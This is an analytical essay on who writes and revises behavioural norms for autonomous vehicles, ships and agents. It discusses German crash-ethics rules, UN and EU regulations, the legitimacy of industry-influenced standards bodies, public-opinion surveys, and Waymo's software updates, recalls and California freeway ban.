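The provision grew out of the Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), a report to the federal transport minister. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of Germany's constitutional court, chaired the commission. Its 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, a Catholic auxiliary bishop, the chairman of the federation of consumer organisations, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, whose cars would have to follow the rules.

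The commission's Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property. When an accident is unavoidable, Rule 9 bans any distinction between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, though general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

The members had trouble reconciling the last two parts of Rule 9. They compared general programming to compulsory vaccination, which reduces everyone's risk but harms a few people who cannot be identified in advance. But they refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. They thought it might be reasonable to choose the course that would kill the fewest people when several were already in immediate danger, but they could not fully agree and called for more research. Legislators enacted the ban on weighing personal traits but not the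 ban on offsetting victims against one another.

Kirchmair's main objection is that the Act doesn't specify whether the number of people at risk should matter. Suppose a car can't stop before hitting five people, but could swerve and kill one person instead. The Act neither requires nor forbids the swerve, so the manufacturer decides. Kirchmair argues that the state's duty to protect life under the European Convention on Human Rights obliges legislators to settle the matter, and that this duty may well favour protecting the larger group. In most real crashes, the car would compare probabilities of injury rather than choose a certain victim. Road users also share the danger, and they can't know beforehand which group they will be in.

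Most German legal scholars reject offsetting some lives against others because the constitution makes human dignity inviolable. The commission cited a 2006 judgment on hijacked aircraft, in which the constitutional court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others because that would treat them as mere instruments. Kirchmair replies that shooting down an aircraft means deliberately killing known people, whereas a rule for road traffic spreads a risk over everyone in advance.

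That reply is persuasive only if the rule spreads the risk fairly evenly. The commission made this a condition when it limited its vaccination argument to programming that reduces the risk to every road user "in equal measure". Someone who usually walks alone will be in the smaller group more often than someone who usually travels by bus, so a rule that always protected the larger group could save lives overall and still leave the person who walks alone worse off. Legislators who want such a rule would need to consider who would be in the smaller group, and how often.

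The commission acknowledged that putting life above property can also lead to injuries, since the damage to property might mean an oil spill from a road tanker or the collapse of a city's power grid. It kept the ranking because cars could feasibly apply it and it seemed likely to prevent the most harm in most cases.

The ban on using personal traits is weak in a different way, because it forbids something cars can't yet do reliably. Kirchmair describes technology that could predict exactly whom a crash would hurt, and sort the victims by age or profession, as a distant dream "or rather—nightmare". The ban therefore barely constrains carmakers today. But a ban is easier to pass before companies have built such a system and customers have paid for it.

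A Mercedes representative said that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants' safety ahead of that of pedestrians, for instance. German regulators responded with a 2022 decree that ruled this out. Under the decree, a car that can save its occupants only by endangering other people must not treat those people's protection as less important.

The European Commission adopted similar bans on weighing personal traits and on putting occupants first in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. It also stated that a car's strategy for avoiding or softening a collision should take account of how vulnerable road users are. An elderly pedestrian is more likely than a young one to die in the same collision. Carmakers therefore have to work out whether a pedestrian's age is a vulnerability they should consider or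 a personal trait they must ignore.

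## What gives anyone the right to write these norms?

Treaty bodies, exchanges and carmakers all have legal power to write rules for autonomous agents, but legal power alone doesn't make a rule-maker legitimate. A rule-maker is legitimate when the people its rules bind or affect have good reason to accept its authority. Lawyers and political theorists have offered five main grounds for legitimacy: the consent of states, representation of those affected, expertise and good results, an open procedure, and acceptance by users. The IMO and the UN vehicle forum WP.29 can claim several of these, but a carmaker that chooses a following distance can claim little beyond its expertise and its customers' acceptance.

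The table gives a rough idea of how far each ground supports four of these rule-makers.

| | IMO | WP.29 | US stock exchange | Carmaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent of states | Yes, treaty by treaty | Yes, and a country can opt out | Only through the law that licenses it | Only through the state that admits its cars |
| Representation of those affected | Through governments | Through governments and invited groups | A few board seats | None required |
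| Expertise and results | Strong, but few crewless ships so far | Strong, with much of it from industry | Strong | Strong |
| Open procedure | Partial | Public papers, no appeal | Public comment and court review | Mostly private |
| Acceptance by users | Shipowners can change flag | Makers need its approvals in many markets | Traders can sometimes go elsewhere | Buyers choose, pedestrians don't |

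### Consent and representation

The first ground is that international rules bind states because the states have freely accepted them. The classic statement of this ground is the 1927 *Lotus* judgment, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice decided a dispute over a collision between a French and a Turkish steamer. The best argument for this view is that there is no authority above states to write a traffic code for the world, whereas a government that agrees to one has to answer for it at home.

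State consent gives the two UN bodies a good claim to write these norms. States chose to join the COLREGs, and a country can decline to apply UN Regulation No. 185. The European Commission (2025) notes that proposals under the 1998 vehicle agreement need a consensus of the parties present and voting, so one country can block a global technical regulation. Under the 1958 agreement, a four-fifths majority is enough. The EU votes there on behalf of its member states, whose ministers settle its position before each meeting.

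Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane object in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006) that weak states often have no real alternative to signing, and that many governments don't represent their people. State consent is also weaker for the specific norms derived from a treaty than for the treaty itself. A state that ratified the COLREGs agreed that ships should give way early, but it wasn't asked whether "early" means three nautical miles.

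A committee can also exceed the mandate that states gave it. Friedman points out that the IMO committee behind the MASS Code is a technical body concerned with safe navigation, yet the Code raises questions under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. For example, the convention defines pollution as something humans introduce into the sea, so it's unclear how it would apply to a spill caused by software acting alone.

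The second ground is that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to take part in that government, as Robert Dahl argued in *After the Revolution?* (1970). A rule can easily disadvantage people who had no part in writing it, such as the owner of the robot that always waits in the narrow corridor. But it is hard to decide who is affected. Robert Goodin argues in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that this depends on what the decision-making body decides, which nobody knows beforehand. A strict version of the principle would therefore give nearly everyone a say in nearly every decision.

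Existing bodies meet a much lower standard. US law requires a stock exchange to give its members fair representation in choosing directors, and to have at least one director who represents investors and the companies whose shares it lists. At the IMO and WP.29, governments are supposed to represent fishing crews and pedestrians as well as shipowners and carmakers, but nobody inside a carmaker has to represent pedestrians.

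### Results, procedure and acceptance

Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, gives the best-known account of the third ground in *Governing in Europe* (1999). He distinguishes "input" legitimacy, earned by doing what citizens want, from "output" legitimacy, earned by solving problems they share. Majority voting works only if the losers trust the majority, and Scharpf thought Europeans lacked a strong enough common identity for that, so the EU had to rely mainly on results. The argument applies even more to global bodies, which have no electorate. UN News presented the UN's case for the June 2026 vote on automated driving as one about safety, trust and avoiding a patchwork of national rules.

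Results can justify a rule only if people agree on what a good result is. Everyone wants ships to avoid collisions. If two robots must keep to the same side of a corridor, engineers may as well pick the side. But engineers have no special insight into whose robot should go first when one has to wait, or how much delay a self-driving car may cause on a slip road. Crewless ships also have little track record yet, so the IMO's claim to good results for them is largely a forecast.

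Benedict Kingsbury, Nico Krisch and Richard Stewart developed the fourth ground in *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law* (2005). They observed that international organisations, networks of officials and private standards bodies now do much of the work of government agencies, usually without the constraints that domestic law places on agencies. They argued that such bodies should be transparent, let outsiders take part, give reasons, stay within their powers and allow some review of their decisions. This approach needs neither a world electorate nor agreement on values. People who lose an argument can at least see why, and can try to show that the reasons were bad.

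American exchanges do best on this test. In the dispute over IEX's delay, rivals and investors commented on the rule, the SEC published its reasons, and a court reviewed them. WP.29 is reasonably open, since it puts its documents online and records objections in its session reports. In the United States, NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) invited the public to comment on the draft. But a cyclists' group that dislikes the final text has no international court in which to challenge it. A carmaker usually chooses the braking rate for its following-distance formula without involving outsiders or publishing its reasons.

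The fifth ground is tacit consent. John Locke argued in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that a person who merely travels freely on the highway tacitly consents to the government's laws. David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that this was like saying a man consents to a captain's authority by staying on the ship, even though others carried him aboard while he slept and he would drown if he left.

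Hume's reply applies to many built-in norms, because users often have no good alternative. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli distinguish standards that compete in a market from those written by a single body that everyone turns to. When users can choose among several standards, their choice is some evidence of which one suits them, but when there is only one, they may use it because everyone else does, as with the main version of an agent protocol.

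Car buyers do have a choice, but they also choose for other people. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan surveyed Americans for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016). In one survey, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Yet participants preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers at all costs. A carmaker guided by sales could therefore build in a norm that its customers think is wrong, and the pedestrians would have no part in the sale. Acceptance is the weakest of the five grounds for any rule that shifts risk onto third parties.

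### Who is in the room

Consent and representation both depend on who speaks for a country. InfluenceMap, a think tank that tracks corporate lobbying, found in *Corporate Capture of the International Maritime Organization* (2017) that business interests partly represented 31% of the countries at a meeting of the IMO's environment committee. Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, reported in *Governance at the International Maritime Organisation* (2018) that governments could appoint anyone to their delegations, including employees of shipping companies, and that journalists could not name speakers without their consent.

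Money gives some registries more influence. IMO dues depend mostly on the tonnage under each flag, and Transparency International found that Panama, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Malta and the Bahamas together paid more than 40% of them. The Marshall Islands reviewed the COLREGs for the IMO's scoping exercise, and a private company based in Virginia runs the country's registry. Each member state still has one vote, but a country that depends on registration fees has a reason not to upset shipowners.

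The IMO has changed somewhat since then. In 2021 its members voted to enlarge the governing council from 40 seats to 52, and it has begun to stream some plenary meetings publicly. The 2017 count also concerned environmental rules, so it's weak evidence about who wrote the MASS Code. But it does show that a state's vote need not reflect its citizens' views.

Two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, run a joint committee that drafts the technical standards for the EU's AI Act. In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 members of this committee, of whom 55% came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. National standards bodies cast the formal votes, so these percentages don't directly measure power. But most of the influence in such a committee comes from drafting text and turning up to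 discuss it, so it matters a good deal how many members each group has.

WP.29's participant categories can be misleading. Its participant list, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *European Noise Barrier Federation (ENBF)*, classes the Alliance for Automotive Innovation as a non-governmental organisation, though it represents carmakers. An administrative committee of member countries decides which outside bodies may attend. In June 2026 the committee admitted SAE China, a society of automotive engineers, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026).

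Invited groups also need time and money to attend. UNECE counted about 90 participants when the drafting group for automated driving met in Shanghai in February 2026. It scheduled further sessions that year in Bangkok, Brussels, Sydney and The Hague. A carmaker can send someone to all five cities much more easily than a pedestrians' association can. The group's successor will have six co-chairs from different regions, which should spread influence among countries, but it will work only in English.

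Industry also does some of the administrative work. In October 2026 a new workshop, chaired by Canada, France and Japan, began discussing how to apply Regulation No. 185. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the workshop's joint secretaries are OICA, the international association of carmakers, and the TÜV Association, which represents companies that inspect and certify vehicles. Participants send their questions and agenda items to the secretaries, who do not decide how to interpret the Regulation.

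Outsiders do better when governments join them. The European Transport Safety Council, an independent road-safety group, proposed eight amendments that autumn with Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the amendments concern the moment when a car hands control back to a person. One would require the person to be able to physically reach the controls, and another would require the car to keep safe control until the handover is complete. The drafting group has until January 2029 to deliver its next proposals.

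### Does industry have to write the rules?

The usual reply to such counts is that industry has the knowledge. Carmakers know what their sensors miss and how their software fails, and officials who wrote rules without them would create duties that nobody could test. American carmakers made this complaint about the careful-driver standard. Companies also pay most of the experts' salaries, which taxpayers would otherwise have to cover.

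Büthe and Mattli's research complicates this reply. They surveyed companies in several countries about international product standards and found that technical skill alone did not give a company influence. Companies did better if their national standards system gave them early notice of new proposals and represented them with a single, coordinated position. European companies often had such a system, while American companies, with many competing standards bodies at home, tended to hear about proposals too late. The final text of a standard can therefore reflect who was better organised, even when everyone involved in drafting it is an expert.

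Knowledge is also a better reason to consult someone than to let them decide. Mobileye's engineers can calculate how many more cars a lane will carry if each car is programmed to brake harder when necessary, but they can't tell from their training whether the extra traffic is worth the shorter gaps. People outside industry know things that its engineers don't. Deck officers know what other crews do when a ship is slow to act, and cyclists know how it feels when a car passes half a metre away.

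It would be reasonable for companies to supply evidence and draft options, and for a body that answers to the public to decide any question that affects how burdens are shared between groups. Making rules by consensus among whoever attends doesn't guarantee this separation of roles, as one small group's experience in 2026 illustrates.

### Animals as road users

In May 2026, an expert from Sentient Futures, a group concerned with how new technology treats animals and other beings that may be able to feel, proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user" in paragraph 2.21 of the UN's draft driving Regulation. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), experts at the meeting noted that the draft already covered animals in practice, since a table in one annex describes their behaviour in as much detail as that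 of pedestrians and cyclists. Some called the definition critical and asked whether a car would have to respond to insects. The experts agreed to return to the proposal in Brussels in July.

The question about insects is fair, because every duty towards road users would extend to whatever the definition covers. But drafters could have limited the definition to animals above a certain size. The table in the annex doesn't fully address the group's concern either. A maker can plan for a dog in the road just to protect the passengers, whereas a dog that counts as a road user is owed some care for its own sake.

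Some people who share the streets with these cars want that care. In October 2025 a Waymo taxi killed KitKat, a popular shop cat in San Francisco. Jackie Fielder, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, then called for letting county voters decide whether to allow driverless cars, a decision California leaves to state agencies.

WP.29 voted on the Regulation in June, before the Brussels meeting, and left the definition unchanged. The July proposals concerned only the guidance document. One of those listed by UNECE would interpret "other road user" to include "sentient entities" that can't be expected to respond predictably to traffic rules, such as children and animals. Another would add animals to the examples of driving situations. A third would name animals and children among safety-relevant objects, including those underneath the vehicle. The word "sentient" would not settle whether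 insects are included, since scientists disagree about whether insects can feel.

The Brussels meeting dealt with nearly 60 requests to change the guidance and accepted many of them. The summaries published in GlobalAutoRegs name several accepted changes, none about animals, but they don't list every decision, so it is unclear from them what happened to the three texts. WP.29 received the revised guidance in November and has not yet adopted it. Even if it includes animals, the guidance creates no new obligations, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) notes, so a maker could treat the wider reading as advice.

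Sentient Futures had no state behind it, and animals can't choose a representative. Because the procedure was open, Sentient Futures still got a hearing and a recorded objection that it could answer, but it did not get a decision before the vote and had nowhere to appeal.

### Rules that people can't read

Taking part is harder without the text. Friedman's analysis of the MASS Code, published on 15 June 2026, relied on an advanced draft because the final version was still not public more than three weeks after its adoption. The adopted text is available now, but shipping companies and states that had attended the session had a head start on everyone else in the weeks before the Code was due to take effect on 1 July.

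UN vehicle regulations are free to read, but some refer to private standards, which readers usually have to buy. UNECE's *Annotated provisional agenda* (2025) shows that WP.29 had still not settled how its regulations should cite or reproduce private standards. Britain has pointed out that the automated-driving texts refer to "ISO 9001 Automotive", which is not a standard citation, so a reader might not know which document to buy.

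Standards bodies sell their texts to help pay for the drafting. If they had to give the texts away, they might depend more on fees from member companies, which could increase industry's influence. Public funding would avoid that, and would cost little compared with building the vehicles.

Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for four standards on toy safety. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' commercial interests. On 5 March 2024 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled for the organisations (case C-588/21 P). The Commission requests harmonised standards, and products that meet them are presumed to comply with the law. The court held that these standards form part of EU law. It also found an overriding public interest in disclosing them, because citizens may need to read them to know whether a product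 complies.

The ruling matters for AI because the standards that CEN and CENELEC are drafting for the AI Act are meant to become harmonised standards. It concerned access to documents that the Commission holds, and did not abolish copyright in standards. It also does not apply to private standards merely because a UN regulation cites them.

### Asking the public

Since most people will never attend a drafting session, researchers have asked them directly. The largest attempt is *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) by Edmond Awad, Sohan Dsouza, Richard Kim and colleagues. Visitors to a website saw a self-driving car that could not avoid killing someone, and chose between two outcomes. The researchers varied the victims' number, age, sex, social status and other traits, and measured how much each trait changed a person's chance of being spared. They collected nearly 40 million decisions from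 233 countries and territories.

The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the preference for humans over pets was weaker in a group of mostly Latin American countries. Respondents in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

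These results can't simply become rules. The respondents chose to visit the site, and those who gave personal details were disproportionately young, male and well educated, so the 40 million answers don't come from a representative sample. The format also shaped the answers. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray showed in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020) that when people were also given the option of treating potential victims equally, most chose it for comparisons based on personal traits such as sex and social status. Abby Everett Jaques objects in *Why the Moral Machine Is a Monster* (2019) that respondents judged a single crash, whereas a programmer sets a policy for all crashes. Someone might save a child over an old man in one crash and still reject a rule that old people count for less.

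Some researchers have gone further and tried to automate the vote. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018), Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues used Moral Machine answers from 1.3 million people to build models that predict how those people would vote on new dilemmas. The system would be quick and would count every respondent, but it would also carry out a majority's wish to discount the old, which German law forbids. Legislatures and constitutional courts exist partly to protect people from such majorities.

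Opinion research is more useful on everyday encounters. Ricci, Shergold and Parkhurst (2021), in *How should automated vehicles interpret the rules of the road?*, found a gap in studies of public attitudes on how people expect automated vehicles to behave towards other road users. Work on marker lamps, which would show that a car is driving itself, has begun to fill a small part of that gap. A Japanese proposal cites a survey in Japan, Britain, the United States and Germany in which about 70% of respondents wanted to be able to tell from outside whether a car was driving itself. GlobalAutoRegs lists a Chinese questionnaire survey on the November 2026 agenda of the UN task force on signalling. People can judge fairly well whether they would like to see a lamp, but they may not have considered that some drivers could take advantage of it, as ships' officers might at sea.

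In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, Lightwood (2026) told the British Parliament that the government was publishing research into public perceptions of self-driving cars' safety to support its draft principles. Perceptions are a poor guide to some of those principles, since a passenger may feel safe in a car that follows too closely. They are better evidence for the principle that a car should behave predictably, because predictability depends partly on what other people expect. The law also requires the minister to consult organisations representing road users, road-safety groups and self-driving vehicle businesses. A survey can reach people those organisations don't represent, but its respondents can't question the draft or propose different wording.

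## How are the norms changed once agents are in use?

How long it takes to change a norm depends mostly on which layer contains it. An amendment to the COLREGs comes into force about two years after states adopt it. Waymo can change how thousands of its cars behave in about two weeks, and US federal law does not require prior approval of the update.

### Six routes to a new rule

The table gives a real example of each route. The times are measured from different starting points, and none includes the years of discussion that may come before a formal proposal.

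| Route | Who can stop a change | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLREGs amendment | More than a third of the states voting at the IMO, or later more than a third of the treaty's parties | A duty for wing-in-ground craft to keep clear | 24 months from adoption (2001–2003) |
| EU technical standard | European Commission, Parliament or Council | RTS 6 | 27 months from ESMA's draft (2015–2018) |
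| US exchange rule | SEC, or later a court | IEX's D-Limit order | 8 months from filing to approval (2019–2020) |
| Amendment to a UN vehicle regulation | More than a fifth of the countries voting, or later more than a fifth of those applying the regulation | A higher speed limit for automated lane keeping | 7 months from adoption (2022–2023) |
| Agent protocol | For MCP, its Lead Maintainers | MCP's dated versions | 3 to 5 months between versions (2024–2025) |
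| Fleet software update | Usually nobody outside the company | Waymo's fix of November 2025 | 18 days from decision to last car |

A COLREGs amendment needs a two-thirds majority in the IMO's safety committee and another in its Assembly. It then takes effect on a set date unless too many states object, so the IMO doesn't have to wait for parliaments to ratify it. One earlier amendment added rules for a new kind of vessel that skims just above the water, and required its pilots to keep well clear of all other vessels when taking off, landing or flying near the surface. States could give autonomous ships their own place in the order of which vessels give way by the same process. But the next regular Assembly is in 2027, so if the change took about two years to take effect, as the earlier one did, it would not bind anyone before 2029.

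Missing a deadline can delay a rule change for longer than the procedure itself takes. The IMO brings most SOLAS amendments into force in batches, once every four years. In May 2026 its safety committee amended SOLAS to let ships carry a new data-exchange radio, and DNV gives January 2028 as the date this takes effect. Another SOLAS amendment, on ship-tracking data, was due for adoption only seven months later but may not take effect until January 2032. The four-year cycle probably also explains why delegations that doubted the 2032 date for a mandatory MASS Code suggested 2036.

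Amendments to UN vehicle regulations move faster. They face the same six-month objection period that the United Nations opened for Regulation No. 185, and only countries that already apply the regulation being amended can object. In the EU, RTS 6 took longer, partly because legislators postponed all of MiFID II by a year. ESMA can act sooner by issuing a briefing, which changes what supervisors ask firms without changing the law. In the United States, some exchange rules, including most fee changes, take effect as soon as the exchange files them, though the SEC can suspend them afterwards.

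Waymo's update is the only example in the table that no outsider had to accept. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo says its Field Safety Committee decided on 30 October to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release. The company installed it in stages from 5 to 17 November. On 2 December it decided to call this a recall, and it filed the report eight days later, when every car already had the new software.

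The same report shows that programmers can change a norm without meaning to. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Together with an older feature meant to keep the cars from holding up buses, this change led some cars to set off again beside school buses that were still stopped, even though nobody had rewritten the rule on school buses.

### The San Francisco power cut

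On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and Waymo cars held up traffic at junctions where the signals had gone dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. California law also requires human drivers to stop at a dark signal and go on only when it is safe. But under a second rule, which Waymo had adopted early in its deployment as a precaution, a car that was unsure could ask for a remote check to confirm its choice.

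The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the first rule mostly worked, but the second caused trouble. Waymo's Chinmay Jain, who is responsible for the cars' driving behaviour, told the city's supervisors that the cars had handled the early stages of the blackout. More and more cars requested checks as the blackout continued into the evening, The Voice of San Francisco reports.

A small increase in requests can cause very long waits. If the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 16 arrive, hardly any cars wait. If 24 arrive each minute, the queue grows by four a minute, so after half an hour 120 cars are stopped in the road and a new request takes six minutes to answer. The stopped cars also make the junctions harder for other cars to interpret, which may lead to more requests. Human drivers hesitate at dark signals too, but they don't all depend on the same remote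 staff for permission to proceed.

*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Fire engines and buses were stuck behind some of the cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a city emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders.

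Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this was a failure of operational management rather than of the cars' software. That is only partly right, because the instruction to ask and wait was a norm in the software. It suited a small fleet with enough people to answer, and Waymo kept it as the fleet grew.

Within three days of the blackout, Waymo was sending its fleet an update that gives the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". The four-way-stop rule stayed the same, but the cars now rely more readily on their own judgement, and Waymo's account gives no figure for how sure a car must now be. The update therefore relaxed a precaution, and anyone crossing those junctions bears part of the risk if Waymo relaxed it too far. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet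 law, called on the company to be much more forthcoming about such incidents.

Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March 2026, according to SFCTA, San Francisco's county transport authority. After its cars were involved in more gridlock on 4 July, Mayor Daniel Lurie asked California for standards on how autonomous vehicles operate during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026)).

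California also lets emergency officials change a fleet's behaviour while it is in use. They can electronically order a company to have its cars leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. The company must answer emergency services' calls within 30 seconds. If its cars break such an order, it may face permit restrictions or a suspension, according to Sierra Daily News. These rules would have helped the dispatcher on hold, but cars leaving an area during a blackout would still have to cross junctions without working traffic lights.

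### The freeway closures

Waymo had trouble with freeway construction zones twice in 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of the first episode. In April, six cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The software had either failed to recognise the zones or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

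Part of the fault was therefore a bad priority order, which Waymo corrected with an update. The new software gave construction zones higher priority, recognised them better, and slowed the car when it might be in one. All the driverless cars had the update by 29 June. According to the recall report, Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, but press reports, including *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026), put the return in late July.

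The update did not solve the problem. Waymo's later recall documents list eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 5 November, three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the incidents in closed lanes. Without the number of freeway miles driven before and after June, it is hard to tell whether the update made such incidents rarer.

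On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. It called their freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The ban would last until Waymo could provide evidence that its cars safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, among other things, but the department did not tell the company how to program a lane change near cones. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too, where the order did not apply.

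Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA on 19 November. One concerned how the cars respond to people directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had finished that update on 6 November. The other concerned closed freeway lanes and still had no permanent remedy on 30 November, when Rivers reported that the recalls appeared to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars. For now, the cars stay off freeways unless a trained specialist is behind the wheel for testing, but they still carry passengers on city streets. The DMV has given no date for a decision.

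### Trying a rule before it binds

Lawmakers can reduce the risk of locking in a bad rule by trying it out first. The MASS Code's experience-building phase is meant to do this. According to DNV, the phase will collect operational data from ships and deal with data formats and who gets access to the data.

The IMO has used this method before. When its treaty on ships' ballast water took effect in 2017, states began an experience-building phase to gather and analyse data, and they started to review the treaty in 2023. That treaty was already binding, so ships had to comply. The MASS Code is voluntary, so the data will come from owners who chose to use it, probably on routes where they expected few problems. The results could make the Code look easier to follow than it is. They would be most useful if states recorded the distances at which ships gave way and how other crews reacted, because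 the COLREGs leave these out.

A pilot scheme can avoid some of this bias by including a comparison group. In October 2016 US exchanges began quoting about 1,200 smaller companies' shares in steps of five cents instead of one, while similar shares kept the old steps. The SEC wanted to test whether wider steps would encourage trading in small companies. The gap between buying and selling prices widened, which made small trades more expensive, and the pilot ended in 2018. Exchanges can run this kind of test because they can apply different rules to different shares, but it would be much harder to compare two yielding rules safely at the same junction.

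The share-price pilot also had a sunset clause, so the rule would lapse on a set date unless regulators renewed it. Such clauses put the burden on those who want to keep a rule, but renewal can become routine. The "limit up-limit down" price bands for US shares began as a pilot in 2013, and the SEC extended them several times before making them permanent in 2019. When a built-in norm lapses in law, it stays in the software until somebody removes it, so programmers would have to include the expiry date or send an update on time.

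### When does an update need fresh approval?

Countries that approve vehicles before sale need rules for software updates that change a car afterwards. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, requires the maker to have an approved system for managing updates. Before releasing an update, the maker must check whether it affects anything covered by the vehicle's type approval. If it does, the maker must get the approval extended or obtain a new one. An identification number in the car shows which version of the approval-relevant software is installed, so an inspector can check it against the records.

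This works best when the original rule contains a number. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a gap of at least 1.6 seconds at 60 kilometres an hour. If an update cut the gap to 1.2 seconds, the maker could hardly claim that the approval was unaffected. The standard of a competent and careful driver contains no such number. The maker is the first to judge whether a change still fits that standard, and it might regard raising the assumed braking rate b in its following-distance formula from 4 to 6 as a minor adjustment. Authorities could prevent this by listing in the approval the values that a maker may not change without asking.

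American regulators usually act after a change has been made. In its recalls over school buses, construction zones and hand signals, Waymo finished updating its cars before it filed the report. This is sensible for an urgent fault, because waiting for officials to review the update would leave a dangerous version on the road. But outsiders first assess the change when it is already in every car.

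### Old and new versions on the same street

An update also affects everyone who has learned to expect the old behaviour. A cyclist who knows that a company's cars wait for a large gap may misjudge one that now accepts a smaller gap. Nothing on the outside of the car shows which software version it runs, and during a staged rollout two cars that look the same may behave differently.

Machines on different versions can also fail when they meet, even if each version works well when every machine runs it. Suppose warehouse robots have always let the lower-numbered robot enter a narrow corridor first, and an update gives priority to the one carrying a load. Suppose also that the two rules give priority to different robots in half of all meetings. When half the robots have the update, half of all meetings are between an old version and a new one, and in half of those, either both robots go or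 both wait. A quarter of all meetings therefore end in a jam, although none did before the update and none will once every robot has it.

The warehouse can avoid this by switching every robot at the same moment. Software agents can compare versions first. In the 2025 versions of MCP, a program opening a connection requests a version, and the other side accepts it or offers one it supports. If they have none in common, they should disconnect. A car can't disconnect from the car in front, so its maker has to make sure each new version is safe alongside people and all the old versions.

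Aviation has kept its norms the most stable. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, although TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, had instructed it to climb. The other crew was already following a TCAS instruction to descend, and the system did not reverse its advice. A later version improved the reversal logic, but European law gave operators until December 2015 to install it. This slow process gave pilots and regulators years to learn what would change, but it also meant that aircraft flew with a known weakness for more than 13 years.

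Neither pace suits every norm. A maker should be able to correct a fault as soon as it has tested the correction. When it wants to change something others rely on, such as how large a gap its cars leave, a period of public notice would give other road users and makers time to adjust, with little inconvenience to the maker.

### Why tightening is easier than loosening

Whether a change tightens or loosens the rules matters as well as its speed. The proof by Lercher and colleagues that old and new law fit together covers only changes that keep everything illegal that was illegal before. Tightening is also easier to manage when versions mix, for a similar reason. Suppose ships may begin to give way anywhere between three and six miles from another vessel, and all ships' software can cope with that range. If states raise the minimum to four miles, a ship with new software still turns within the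 range that older software can handle. If they lower it to two miles, a ship with older software may treat the newer ship as failing to give way, and manoeuvre at the wrong moment.

A regulator can also tighten a rule before anyone understands the fault. California acted six days after Waymo's cars entered the closure near Burlingame, while the company was still looking for a remedy. In a recall over flooded roads, Waymo had likewise given every affected car stricter weather limits and new maps by 20 April 2026, while the permanent fix was still in development (NHTSA, 2026). Loosening a limit requires evidence that the newly permitted behaviour is safe, and the old limit has kept the cars from gathering much of that evidence.

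Stricter rules can cause harm. The remote check at dark signals was an extra precaution, but it blocked fire engines. Keeping Waymo's cars off freeways sends them onto city streets, where they meet more pedestrians and cyclists. A rule that is too strict may also prevent a machine from lawfully reaching its destination, which is why Shoham and Tennenholtz required a useful law to leave every agent a workable plan.

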